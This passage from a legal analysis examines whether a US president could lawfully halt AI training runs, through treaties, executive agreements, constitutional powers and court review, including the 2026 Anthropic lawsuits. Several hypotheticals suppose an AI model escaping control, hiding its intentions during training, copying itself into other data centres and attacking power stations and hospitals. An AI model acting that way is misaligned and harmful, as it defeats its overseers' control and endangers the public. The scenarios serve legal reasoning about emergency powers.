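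Past orders could also count as evidence of how the executive branch has read the law. Such earlier readings were part of the government's problem in the tobacco case, and Justice Kavanaugh included them in his list for the major questions doctrine. The four AI orders state a preference for leaving companies alone, but none says that the president lacks the power to do otherwise, so they damage the president's case less than they might appear to. Trump claimed in September that existing laws already let him rein in AI threats. A challenger can fairly say that no president has used the DPA or IEEPA to stop a training run, but these orders don't show that any president has disclaimed the power to do so.

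## A halt made under an international agreement

Order E would carry out a pause the president had agreed to with China. The agreement might help him in court. The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", and the Supreme Court has sometimes let presidents change domestic legal rights through agreements with foreign governments. How much the agreement helps depends on what it promises and who approved it.

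### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As of 5 December 2026, no published agreement requires the United States or China to pause AI training. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year. At their May summit in Beijing, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). A week later, Trump confirmed that he and Xi had discussed AI safeguards (NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*, 2026). US and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

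The Washington summit produced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a plan for a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

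On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

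A country can keep a promise to exchange views by attending a meeting. If Trump signed order E today, he would have no pause agreement to carry out, and order E would differ from order A only in its preamble. But the incident channel could make a quick agreement possible after an accident. Suppose that Trump and Xi agree that each country will stop all training runs above 10^26 operations for 90 days.

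### Four forms of agreement

The agreement could take four forms, which have very different effects inside the United States:

- A self-executing treaty becomes federal law when the United States ratifies it. Two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the treaty must show that it takes effect without further legislation.
- A non-self-executing treaty needs the same Senate vote, but it binds the country only internationally until Congress passes a statute to carry it out.
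- An agreement authorised by Congress rests on an ordinary statute. The Tariff Act of 1897, for example, let the president make commercial agreements with other countries on certain matters.
- A sole executive agreement is one the president makes on his own authority, without a vote in either house.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a treaty is self-executing. If each country "undertakes to pause" large training runs, a court would probably read the treaty as a promise to act later. If the treaty bans anyone in either country from starting such a run, and says the ban takes effect immediately as domestic law, the Senate would know it was voting on a binding rule.

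### A World Court judgment in a Texas courtroom

The leading case on turning an international promise into domestic law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for his part in the 1993 murder of two teenage girls in Houston. The police had not told him of his right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to ask to contact the Mexican consulate, but he raised the point too late under Texas procedural rules.

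In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled for Mexico in a case about 51 such prisoners. It held that American courts had to reconsider the prisoners' convictions and sentences regardless of state procedural rules. In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that the United States would comply "by having State courts give effect to the decision". The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court upheld their refusal 6–3.

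Nobody disputed that the United States had an international obligation to comply with the World Court's judgment, but the Supreme Court had to decide whether a Texas judge was bound to treat that obligation as law. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, concluded from the wording of the treaties that the judge was not. One treaty gave the World Court power to hear the dispute but did not specify the effect of its judgment. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the World Court's decisions, which Roberts read as a promise that governments would act later. The Charter's only remedy for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Medellín's lawyers also couldn't name any country whose own courts treated these judgments as binding.

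Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the case was closer than Roberts suggested. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the majority had relied too heavily on wording that gives little indication of domestic effect. He pointed to a 1796 case in which the Court had enforced the peace treaty with Britain against a Virginia law on wartime debts, although Congress had passed no statute to carry out that part of the treaty. Anyone drafting a pause treaty can avoid this argument by stating its domestic effect plainly.

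### Why Bush's memorandum fell in category three

Bush's lawyers argued that his memorandum belonged in category one because the treaties obliged the country to comply, and so implicitly authorised the president to make it comply. Roberts rejected this, reasoning that the Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would not operate as domestic law, so it could not have authorised the president to give them that effect by himself. He also held that this understanding implicitly prohibited the president from doing so, which put the memorandum in category three.

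The government also argued that Congress had acquiesced. Roberts replied that acquiescence matters only in category two, and that Congress had not acquiesced anyway. In earlier World Court cases, presidents had refused to comply, changed a federal rule, or asked state officials for help. When the World Court tried to delay an execution in Virginia in 1998, the federal government told the Supreme Court that federal officials could use "only persuasion" on the state.

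This reasoning has an odd consequence for order E. Suppose the Senate approves a treaty in which both countries undertake to pause, and Congress then passes no statute. An order based on that treaty would fall in category three. If the president had signed the same deal without the Senate, he could at least argue for category two. Swaine's point about presidents avoiding Congress applies here too.

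Roberts's step from "not authorised" to "prohibited" is open to the objection Vinson made in the steel case, since a Senate that accepts a promise may be leaving the method of keeping it for later. Lower courts would still follow the step because it is part of the Court's reasoning. They would also have to respect the limit Roberts put on it, which is that the president may still comply by other lawful means. If the DPA or IEEPA covers a particular training run, a non-self-executing treaty does not remove the president's power under that statute.

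### What presidents have done alone

Presidents have had more success with sole executive agreements. In November 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government, which in return transferred to the United States its claims for money that Americans owed it. One claim was for a deposit that a Russian metalworking company had left with August Belmont, a New York banker, before the Soviet government confiscated the company's property. Belmont's executors refused to pay. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president could make this agreement without the Senate's consent, and that the agreement overrode any New York policy against confiscation.

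The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *United States v. Pink* (1942), a case about the New York assets of a Russian insurance company. Justice Douglas wrote that the president had a "modest implied power" to settle claims that stood in the way of recognising a foreign government. Ten years later, Douglas was the only justice to accept all of Black's reasoning against Truman. His two votes are consistent if the power in the Russian cases was as modest as he said.

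The broadest ruling is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), reproduced by FindLaw. California had required insurers to disclose details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors claim unpaid money. President Clinton had agreed with Germany on a compensation fund of 10 billion marks, and his officials were trying to get insurers to cooperate voluntarily. The agreement had no clause overriding state laws, and Clinton had promised only his "best efforts" to make states respect the fund. The Court still struck down California's law, 5–4, because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that the Court had never before used an executive agreement without such a clause to displace state law.

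Breedon (2007), in *Garamendi's Unspoken Assumptions*, argues for reading *Garamendi* narrowly. She thinks the Court assumed a formal legal source for the president's policy, a connection to a foreign entity, and some sign that the president meant to displace the state law. A signed pause agreement would supply the formal source, but the foreign connection is harder to find when an American company trains on its own chips with American money.

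All three cases set aside state law or policy. They show that a state cannot obstruct the country's foreign policy, but they are much less useful for deciding how the president and Congress divide power. If Texas passed a law protecting its data centres from a valid pause agreement, these cases would help the federal government defeat that law, but they would not establish that the president could impose the pause on his own.

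None of these agreements made an American company stop lawful work, either. Justice Stone, who agreed with the result in *Belmont* on narrower grounds, noted that paying the United States put no new burden on the debtor, who owed the money anyway. Order E would create a new duty, whereas the insurers in the California case were escaping one.

### Why past settlements did not help Bush

Bush's lawyers relied on these cases and on the Iran settlement as a source of power independent of any treaty. Roberts replied that they covered only "a narrow set of circumstances", in which presidents settled civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals. That power rested on a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" that went back more than 200 years and that Congress had long known about and had not challenged.

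Bush had nothing comparable. His lawyers could not identify any earlier presidential order to state courts, and the government had called the memorandum "unprecedented action" in another case. Order E would have the same weakness, because none of the earlier halts, from Taft's oil order to the offshore wind suspensions, carried out an international agreement. The government could describe the practice more broadly, as presidents making bargains with other countries, but the Court has already refused to extend the claims cases that far.

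Order E is still stronger than Bush's memorandum in two respects. It would not reopen criminal judgments, an area that states normally control. The president would also have an agreement with China, while Bush acted by memorandum. Quigley, in *President Bush's Directive on Foreigners Under Arrest*, explains that the Texas court drew this distinction because Congress had accepted presidents resolving disputes by executive agreement but not by a memorandum to the attorney general. The distinction helps the president, but a ban on American research would still not be the settlement of a dispute.

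### The president's best argument

Congress can stop American training runs by statute, but it cannot negotiate with Xi. If each government fears that the other will keep training, neither may be willing to stop first. They could then pause only by agreement, with the United States banning training by its developers in exchange for China doing the same. Douglas reasoned in *Pink* that the power to recognise governments would mean little if the president could not remove the obstacles to recognition. The government could similarly argue that the power to negotiate a pause would mean little if the president could not carry it out.

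It would also quote the Court's statement in *Garamendi*, taken from an earlier case, that in foreign policy "congressional silence is not to be equated with congressional disapproval". And it would stress the need to act quickly. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on 20 December. The two presidents speak that night through the incident channel, and each agrees to stop large runs by morning. Members of Congress are leaving for the holidays, and the deal could collapse before they return.

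A challenger would answer that a good reason for a rule does not give the president power to make it. Roberts accepted that Bush's reasons, including other countries' respect for the same treaty, were "plainly compelling", but Bush still lost. Telling private companies what they may do with their own computers is lawmaking, even when the president does it to carry out an international agreement. Otherwise a president could gain power over almost any industry by getting a foreign leader to make the same promise. Truman, for example, could have justified seizing the steel mills by first agreeing with Britain that both countries would keep their mills open.

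The challenger has the better argument against a 90-day ban. The need for China's cooperation is an excellent reason for Congress to authorise a pause, but it doesn't explain why the president may act without Congress. The government can fairly say that a bargain with China is not a pretext, because Chinese training runs may be as dangerous as American ones. That would make a judge more sympathetic, but the government would still need a source of presidential power for the order.

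The need for speed helps the president more, but mainly for the first few days. A halt agreed overnight after an accident would resemble the short, self-ending measure whose legality Frankfurter left undecided. That comparison fails if diplomats spend months negotiating, because the president could ask Congress for authority in the meantime. The two governments have been discussing AI safety since May.

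Time matters even more for the kind of halt Barnett and Scher favour. They want countries to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and they think a halt might have to last for decades. An emergency would not justify leaving Congress out of a project that long.

### Placing order E

| Form of the pause agreement | Legal support for order E | Likely category |
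|---|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty | The treaty, which has the force of a statute | One |
| Non-self-executing treaty with a statute to carry it out | The statute | One |
| Non-self-executing treaty without a statute | An international promise only | Three, under *Medellín* |
| Agreement authorised by Congress | The authorising statute | One |
| Sole executive agreement | The president's foreign affairs powers and a narrow practice of settling claims | Two, but probably unlawful for purely domestic runs |
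| The talks and statements of 2026 | Nothing that order A lacks | Two, with order A |

A self-executing treaty does not fit Jackson's wording exactly, because he wrote about authorisation by Congress and the House does not vote on treaties. A court would probably still treat an order made under the treaty as authorised, since such a treaty is equivalent to an act of the legislature. The treaty would have to comply with the Constitution, and Congress could override it in domestic law with a later statute.

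A sole executive agreement makes order E slightly stronger than order A within category two, because the president has some recognised power to make agreements. He would lose that position if Congress rejected the agreement, or if it passed the FRONTIER Act and he justified the pause by citing an imminent catastrophic risk. He would then have to argue that his foreign affairs powers exclude Congress altogether.

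The safest route is a short statute authorising reciprocal pauses. Stevens noted that Congress already requires a 120-day waiting period before international fishery agreements take effect. A waiting period would be useless for an emergency halt, but Congress could let a pause begin at once and end after, say, 20 days unless both houses approved it.

Without a statute, the president should promise only what he can deliver. He could stop large training runs on federal computers as in order D, block foreign rentals under IEEPA, ask American developers to pause voluntarily, and promise his best efforts to get legislation. China might refuse to stop its own developers in return for so little. But if he promised a complete halt and a court then blocked order E, the United States could be in breach of its agreement after a few weeks, and China would have good reason to resume training.

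## Acting on the president's own constitutional power

Order A cites only the Constitution. In category two, the president needs a constitutional power that covers the order, even if he shares it with Congress. In category three, the power must also be exclusive, so that Congress cannot override it by statute. Few powers besides the pardon power meet that test, but the Supreme Court held in Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015) that the power to recognize foreign governments does.

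### The passport case

In 2002 Congress passed a law requiring the secretary of state to record "Israel" as the place of birth on the passport of any American citizen born in Jerusalem who asked for it. No president since Truman had acknowledged any country's sovereignty over the city, and the State Department's policy was to write only "Jerusalem". Menachem Zivotofsky was born there that year to American parents, who asked for "Israel" and sued when officials refused.

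The lawsuit ended with *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which six Supreme Court justices agreed that Congress could not impose the passport rule. The government accepted that refusing to follow the statute put the president in category three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, held that the president could win only if his power over the issue was both "exclusive" and "conclusive." That power was recognition, which means formally deciding whether a foreign state or government is legitimate and where its borders lie.

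Kennedy looked at four kinds of evidence:

- **Text.** The Constitution never mentions recognition, but it directs the president to receive ambassadors, which in the 18th century amounted to recognising the country that sent them. He also negotiates treaties and nominates ambassadors, while Congress cannot open relations with a foreign state by itself.
- **Practical need.** Foreign governments must know whether their ambassadors will be received and whether their officials can be sued. Kennedy thought the country had to speak "with one voice" on this, and that only the president could do so at all times.
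- **Precedent.** Earlier decisions, including the two on Roosevelt's agreement with the Soviet Union, described recognition as the president's job. None of them had involved a conflict with Congress.
- **History.** George Washington received an envoy from revolutionary France in 1793 without consulting Congress, and most later presidents also decided alone. Andrew Jackson and Lincoln had preferred to involve Congress, so Kennedy admitted that the history was "not all on one side".

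The government had asked for much more, including "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers". It relied on a 1936 decision that called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. Kennedy refused to accept this "unbounded power". The 1936 case was about an arms embargo that Congress had authorised, so it did not show that a president could defy Congress. He added that Congress could still respond to a recognition decision by imposing an embargo, refusing to confirm an ambassador or even declaring war.

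Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justice Alito, wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs. He doubted that recognition was an exclusive power, because the Constitution presents receiving ambassadors as a duty and gives the Senate a share of the powers over treaties and appointments. Even if the power was exclusive, he thought that listing a birthplace on a passport was not an act of recognition. Justice Scalia, in a separate dissent that Roberts and Alito joined, warned that reasoning from practical need would "systematically favor the unitary President over the plural Congress".

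The Congressional Research Service's legal analysis *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) suggests that the ruling's reasoning could help presidents in later disputes over foreign affairs. It might, but it would not help order A much. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and the Yale Journal on Regulation points out in a discussion of AI policy that a president who wants legislation on that subject must persuade Congress to take the initiative. There is no precedent or settled practice of presidents controlling domestic research. Foreign governments need a single answer about whether their ambassadors have legal immunity, but not about whether a company in Texas may train a model.

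The ruling might help a president negotiating a pause with China. If Congress ordered him to tell Xi that the United States opposed any pause, he could argue that Congress may not dictate what he says in the talks. Even that argument would extend the ruling, because Kennedy limited it to recognition. It would not cover carrying out the pause at home, which would mean regulating American companies.

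### Command of the armed forces

As commander in chief, the president can tell the Pentagon to stop training a model on military computers. Even this power is not wholly exclusive, because the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces.

A private training run would come within the president's power as commander in chief if it were part of the fighting. Suppose the United States is at war, and the enemy's navy is secretly using a rented data centre in Virginia to train a model that guides missiles towards American ships. The president would have a strong claim to stop that run, but a much weaker claim to stop an American company from training a general-purpose model that might one day have military uses. Truman lost in 1952 even though steel was going into ammunition for soldiers already in combat.

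### Repelling an attack

The main precedent on sudden attack comes from the Civil War. In April 1861, after Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter, Lincoln ordered a naval blockade of Southern ports while Congress was out of session. The navy captured several merchant ships, including one carrying coffee that belonged to residents of Richmond. The owners argued that only Congress could put the country at war.

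In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a president has no power to start a war, but is "bound to resist force by force" if someone else starts one. Grier added that the president need not wait for "any special legislative authority" and decides how much force the crisis demands.

Lincoln also had help from Congress. Statutes of 1795 and 1807 already let presidents use the militia and the armed forces against invasion and insurrection. In August 1861 Congress approved his earlier orders as if it had authorised them in advance. Grier held that this approval would cure any defect in Lincoln's authority, without conceding that Lincoln needed it. The four dissenters on the Supreme Court thought that only Congress could recognise the conflict as a civil war, and that it did so in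 an act passed on 13 July 1861.

The case is therefore better authority for category two than for category three. No statute forbade the blockade, and the government's lawyer told the justices that they did not have to decide what would happen if Congress refused to declare war during an invasion.

If a model in training gained access to the internet and started shutting down power stations, cutting off the data centre would be resisting force, provided a court accepted that a cyberattack counts as force. No court has settled whether Grier's reasoning, which concerned foreign nations and rebel states, also covers a model. A challenger could object that it does not, but the objection seems weak. If a president may stop an enemy from bombing a power station, he should not have to find out who is controlling a model before he stops it from doing the same damage.

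This would justify stopping the attacking model, but order A would also stop every other company's large runs. The president would need facts connecting those runs to the attack. For example, the model might have copied itself into several companies' clusters, and investigators might not yet know which ones. If checking them takes three days, the president has a good argument for a three-day stop at the suspected clusters. Order A would last thirty times as long and would also cover companies unconnected to the attack.

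### Protecting the government's own work

In 1889 David Neagle, a deputy marshal, was guarding Justice Stephen Field in California because David Terry had threatened to harm Field. Terry attacked Field, and Neagle shot Terry dead. California held Neagle for murder. A federal statute protected officers who acted "in pursuance of a law of the United States", but no statute provided bodyguards for judges.

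In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court decided that Neagle should go free because a duty fairly inferred from the Constitution could count as "a law". It held that the president's duty to see the laws faithfully executed went beyond the express terms of statutes. The president could, for example, guard the mail against robbers or protect timber on public land from thieves without a specific act of Congress.

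In *Neagle*, the Court compared guarding a judge to hygiene, which protects a community's health better than treating people who are already ill. Government lawyers defending a halt could cite this passage and argue that stopping a dangerous training run is also prevention. But Neagle himself was protecting a known person from a known threat, while order A is more like closing every gun shop in California in case somebody shot a judge.

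Five years later, the Court approved a broader use of federal power in *In re Debs* (1895). The American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, had boycotted trains carrying Pullman sleeping cars in 1894. The government obtained an injunction against obstructing interstate commerce and the mail, and a court jailed the union's leaders for disobeying it. The Supreme Court upheld their punishment. Justice David Brewer wrote that the "strong arm of the national government" could "brush away all obstructions" to commerce or the mail.

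Brewer based that seemingly sweeping power on acts of Congress as well as on the presidency. He listed six federal statutes on interstate rail transport, beginning in 1866, and reasoned that Congress had taken direct control of the subject. Congress has not done the same for AI training. The government had also asked a judge for an injunction, and Brewer praised it for doing so instead of relying on soldiers. The injunction was meant to keep commerce moving, whereas order A would stop a large part of an industry.

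These two cases could cover a training run if the model was breaking into federal payment systems, disrupting air traffic control or jamming railway signals. Good evidence that a particular run was about to do so might be enough, since Field's guard did not have to wait for Terry to strike. The president could have officials protect the systems and probably shut off the machines behind the attack. If there was time, he could do as the government did in *Debs* and ask a judge to order the data centre's owner to stop.

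The limits of this protective power are unsettled. In October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard to protect federal staff and property in and around Chicago. A lower court blocked the deployment, and in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) the Supreme Court voted 6–3 not to lift that order. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* calls the decision narrow but says it has broad implications.

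The government had claimed an inherent power to use the military to protect federal staff and property, but the majority did not decide whether that power existed. It reasoned that the Guard statute applied only when the president could not "execute the laws" with regular troops, and the government argued that protective work did not count as executing the laws. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, wrote that the decision did not affect the power presidents have long claimed to use regular troops for protection. Justice Alito, in dissent, objected that the majority had not explained why the same power could not justify using the Guard.

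A president could cite Kavanaugh if he sent soldiers to defend a federal computer system. Sending them to enforce order A at a private data centre would be much harder to justify. The Posse Comitatus Act bars the military from executing the laws unless the Constitution or a statute expressly allows it, and enforcing a ban against private companies looks very much like executing a law.

### Executive power in general

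The president's last option is the clause that gives him "the executive Power". Kennedy did not need that clause in the passport case because he found the recognition power in more specific ones. Justice Thomas relied on it to reach the same result on passports, because he thought it gives the president whatever foreign affairs powers the Constitution does not assign to anyone else.

Even Thomas's theory would not support order A, because the theory concerns foreign affairs and the Constitution assigns the regulation of interstate commerce to Congress. Thomas also left open what should happen when the president's leftover power conflicts with a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

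A claim to executive power without such limits would be even harder to defend. In the tariff case, the government conceded to the Supreme Court that presidents have no inherent power over peacetime tariffs, and it is hard to see why they would have one over domestic computing. Just Security has criticised several of Trump's executive orders for appearing to claim a "roving authority" to override legislation, which it considers incompatible with Jackson's approach.

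Whether a general executive power covers halting a training run does not depend on any particular fact about the run. If "executive power" includes stopping AI research when the president thinks it dangerous, it also includes stopping car production or gene editing on the same ground.

### An attack under way and a forecast of danger

All of these precedents become more useful as the danger becomes more specific.

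| What officials know | Best constitutional argument | What the president could probably stop without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| A model is disabling hospitals and power stations from a known data centre | Repelling an attack | That model and the machines it is using, until the attack ends |
| The model has copied itself to other clusters, but nobody knows which | Repelling an attack | The suspect clusters, for as long as it takes to check them |
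| A particular run is about to break into a federal payment system | Protecting federal functions | Probably that run, briefly |
| Experts think next year's models could cause a catastrophe | Executive power in general | Nothing at private companies |

The forecast could involve the greatest danger of the four. Suppose government scientists estimate a 10% chance that a model trained this winter will escape control and kill a million people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, far more than in most cyberattacks. A president might reasonably think it absurd that he can stop a model from turning off a hospital's lights but has to let this training continue.

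The president's best argument is that waiting for an attack could make the power to repel it useless. A sufficiently capable model might hide its intentions during training, copy itself widely and attack only when nobody could shut it down. The argument is serious, and the precedents do not really answer it, because Grier and his colleagues were dealing with enemies that a government could still fight after the first shot, as Lincoln did when he blockaded the South after Fort Sumter.

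The argument supports acting early, but not necessarily without Congress. If the danger is months away, Congress has time to consider the scientists' estimate and decide whether a 10% risk justifies stopping an industry. The Constitution lets the president call both houses into session on extraordinary occasions. Such an estimate also depends on disputed assumptions, and another president could produce one for almost any technology he disliked.

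The answer could be different if the forecast concerned the next few hours. Suppose engineers find on a Saturday night that a model in training has been secretly preparing to copy itself out of the data centre and could succeed before morning. The attack has not begun, but officials know which run is dangerous, what it is about to do and roughly when. That is close to the threat against Field. The president could probably order that run to stop while he asked Congress or a judge to act.

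### Where order A falls

A presidential order halting AI training arguably falls in category two, because Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden such a halt. Its AI laws mostly instruct federal officials, and the bills on halting training are still pending.

To argue that order A falls in category three, a challenger would point to Congress's promotion of AI and its preference for voluntary standards. The challenger would add that Congress has already decided when presidents may control private industry in an emergency, by setting conditions in the DPA and IEEPA that order A would ignore. Those conditions would hardly restrain a president who could avoid them by citing the Constitution instead.

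That last point is the strongest part of the challenger's case, and some judges would accept it. But it depends on reading limits on particular powers as a ban on everything outside them, and Congress did not write either statute as a complete code for dangerous technology. Without something like the 1947 vote on seizures, order A belongs in category two, though fairly close to category three.

The order would probably still be unlawful if it rested on the president's own constitutional power. None of the president's constitutional powers, shared or exclusive, covers a 90-day ban on every large private training run, and past practice does not supply the missing authority. In category three the order would almost certainly fail, because Congress can plainly regulate an industry that buys chips, sells services and raises money across the country.

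If a model was attacking, a narrower order that stopped only the runs connected with the attack, and only for a few days, would probably survive in category two, because the president would have a real constitutional power to rely on. The president's lawyers should write it separately from order A, whose weak claim over the whole industry could otherwise endanger this order's good claim over one data centre.

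### If Congress forbade a halt

If Congress passed a law barring federal officials from stopping or delaying the training of an AI model, Order A would clearly fall in category three and would fail. The president could veto the bill, but if two-thirds of each house overrode him, keeping the order in place would defy an unusually clear statement of what Congress wanted. If the law took effect halfway through the 90 days, the order would then lose whatever legal support it had.

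An attack would raise a harder question. The president's lawyers should first argue that the law does not apply, since Congress presumably meant to protect research, not a model that was shutting down hospitals. A judge could agree without deciding who has the final say in an emergency. If the law expressly covered attacks, the president would have to claim that Congress cannot stop him from defending the country. That claim is plausible for a few hours or days, but the *Prize Cases* do not establish it, because Lincoln was not defying a statute.

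### If Congress could not meet

The president's position would be strongest if an attack had prevented Congress from assembling. A court could then infer nothing about Congress's wishes from its silence, so the order would fall in category two unless an existing statute forbade it. The usual objection to a claim of emergency power, that the president should ask Congress, would also not apply.

Even if Congress could not meet, the president would need a danger serious enough to justify the halt, because Congress's absence does not give him a general power to make laws. If a model had disrupted flights and communications across the country and other training runs might be helping it, a court could well uphold a short halt to all large runs. If a snowstorm kept Congress from meeting and the president was worried about next year's models, a court probably would not uphold the halt.

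Such a gap can last months. Lincoln announced his blockade on 19 April 1861, Congress met on 4 July, and it approved his orders on 6 August, 109 days after the announcement. A modern Congress could usually assemble much faster. An order halting AI training should therefore expire soon after Congress can meet, perhaps within five days, unless Congress extends it.

Congress could also approve the halt retroactively, as it did for Lincoln. Its approval might protect officials who had enforced the halt, but it would be a poor basis for prosecuting a company that had kept training before then. Grier accepted that an objection to retroactive approval might carry some weight in a criminal trial.

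A holiday recess would not count as an inability to meet, since members can fly back to Washington. On 5 December 2026 Congress is in session and negotiating a spending bill, so a president who signed order A that day could not claim that Congress was unable to meet.

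## How a court would review the order

A company that receives a halt order can obey it, ignore it or sue. A judge would use the Youngstown categories to decide how much power the president has, but only if the company is entitled to sue, has named the right official and has brought a claim the law recognises. A 90-day order could expire before the court rules, so the timing of the ruling can matter as much as the outcome.

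### Who sues whom

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning the defendant's conduct has injured them, or soon will, in a way a court can remedy. A developer planning a training run above 10^26 operations would easily qualify, as would a cloud company that had to cancel a rental for such a run. A business that only hoped to buy next year's model probably would not, because nobody can tell what the model would have been worth to it.

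The developer would sue the officials who enforce the order. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867) the Supreme Court refused to order President Andrew Johnson not to enforce the Reconstruction Acts, and judges have avoided issuing injunctions against presidents ever since. An injunction against the officials is usually enough, because a president relies on them to carry out his orders. In *Youngstown*, the steel companies sued the commerce secretary and won.

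It is not obvious which official would enforce order A. Only Congress can create a crime, and order A cites no statute, so a developer would face no fine or prison term for ignoring it. The government would have to ask a court for an injunction, as it did against the railway union in 1894, or send officers to the data centre. A bold developer could keep training and wait for the government to act. That would be much riskier under order C, since a wilful violation of IEEPA carries up to 20 years in prison.

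### Choosing a claim

Plaintiffs usually challenge federal officials' actions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets a court set aside a final agency decision that exceeds the agency's legal authority, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary" because the agency has not explained it sensibly. A developer can therefore win under the APA even if a statute authorizes the halt, as the offshore wind companies did when officials gave poor reasons. But the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency, so the developer must challenge a decision by someone below him, such as a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop training.

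A developer can also argue, as the steel companies did, that the order violates the Constitution because the president had no power to issue it. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) limits this argument. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to keep the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard open, arguing that officials had broken the procedures in a base-closing law and that the president had therefore exceeded his authority by approving the closure. The Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It distinguished the steel case, in which the government had conceded that no statute authorised the seizure. The base-closing law left the decision to the president's discretion, so the Court would not review it.

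*Dalton* gives a president a reason to cite a statute even if it fits badly, because the government could then describe the lawsuit as a dispute about the statute and ask the judge to dismiss the constitutional claim. In August 2025 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, used *Dalton* this way against groups seeking foreign aid money that Trump had withheld. The tactic should not work for order A. If no statute covers the order, the president still needs a constitutional power to issue it, and the Court decided the question of that power in 1952.

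The remaining option is an ultra vires claim, a claim that an official acted without any legal authority. Such claims are very hard to win after *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The commission had licensed a private company to store nuclear waste in west Texas, and the state and a landowner challenged the licence without having become parties to the licensing proceeding. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge 6–3, holding that an ultra vires claim against an agency succeeds only if the agency has violated a specific statutory prohibition and the challenger has no other adequate route to court.

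The need for a specific prohibition separates the versions of order B. Section 101 of the DPA provides that its powers "shall not be used" to control general civilian distribution without the two findings, so a ban without them would break an express rule. A ban with both findings but no other use for the chips may exceed the power to allocate, but it is hard to find a sentence in the Act that forbids it. Similarly, IEEPA expressly excludes informational materials, but a ban on purely domestic training would fall outside the powers it grants without violating an express prohibition.

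| Order | Best claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Constitutional claim against the enforcing officials | Showing that the president has no power of his own to fall back on |
| B | APA claim against the agency that allocates the chips | The discretion the DPA gives the president |
| C | APA claim against the agency that blocks the deals | Judges' reluctance to question an emergency |
| C, if rewritten to use export controls | Constitutional or ultra vires claim | Congress exempted these controls from APA review |
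| D | APA claim against the policy, and a separate claim for grant money | The two claims may belong in different courts |
| E, resting on a sole executive agreement | Constitutional claim against the enforcing officials | Deference in foreign affairs |

### The Anthropic lawsuits

The closest AI example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, in which Hegseth had threatened to invoke the DPA. On 27 February 2026, the day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude it from military systems. Anthropic is the only American company to have received that designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

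Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded company go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic took the rest of its case to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and her final ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 August.

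| Anthropic's claim | Lin's ruling |
|---|---|
| The government punished it for its public statements | Anthropic won |
| The government gave it no notice or chance to respond | Anthropic won |
| The designation and the contractor ban violated the APA | Anthropic won, and the government conceded that no statute supported the contractor ban |
| Individual agencies unlawfully cut it off | Anthropic won against nine agencies and lost against those that had taken no final action |
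| Trump's directive was ultra vires | Anthropic lost |

The ultra vires claim, which failed, most resembles a challenge to order A. Lin began with the steel case and accepted that a court can stop agencies from carrying out a presidential order that rests on neither a statute nor the Constitution. But Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing, and under *Dalton* a complaint that the president exceeded his statutory authority is not a constitutional claim. The company also had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he might have over agencies' purchases.

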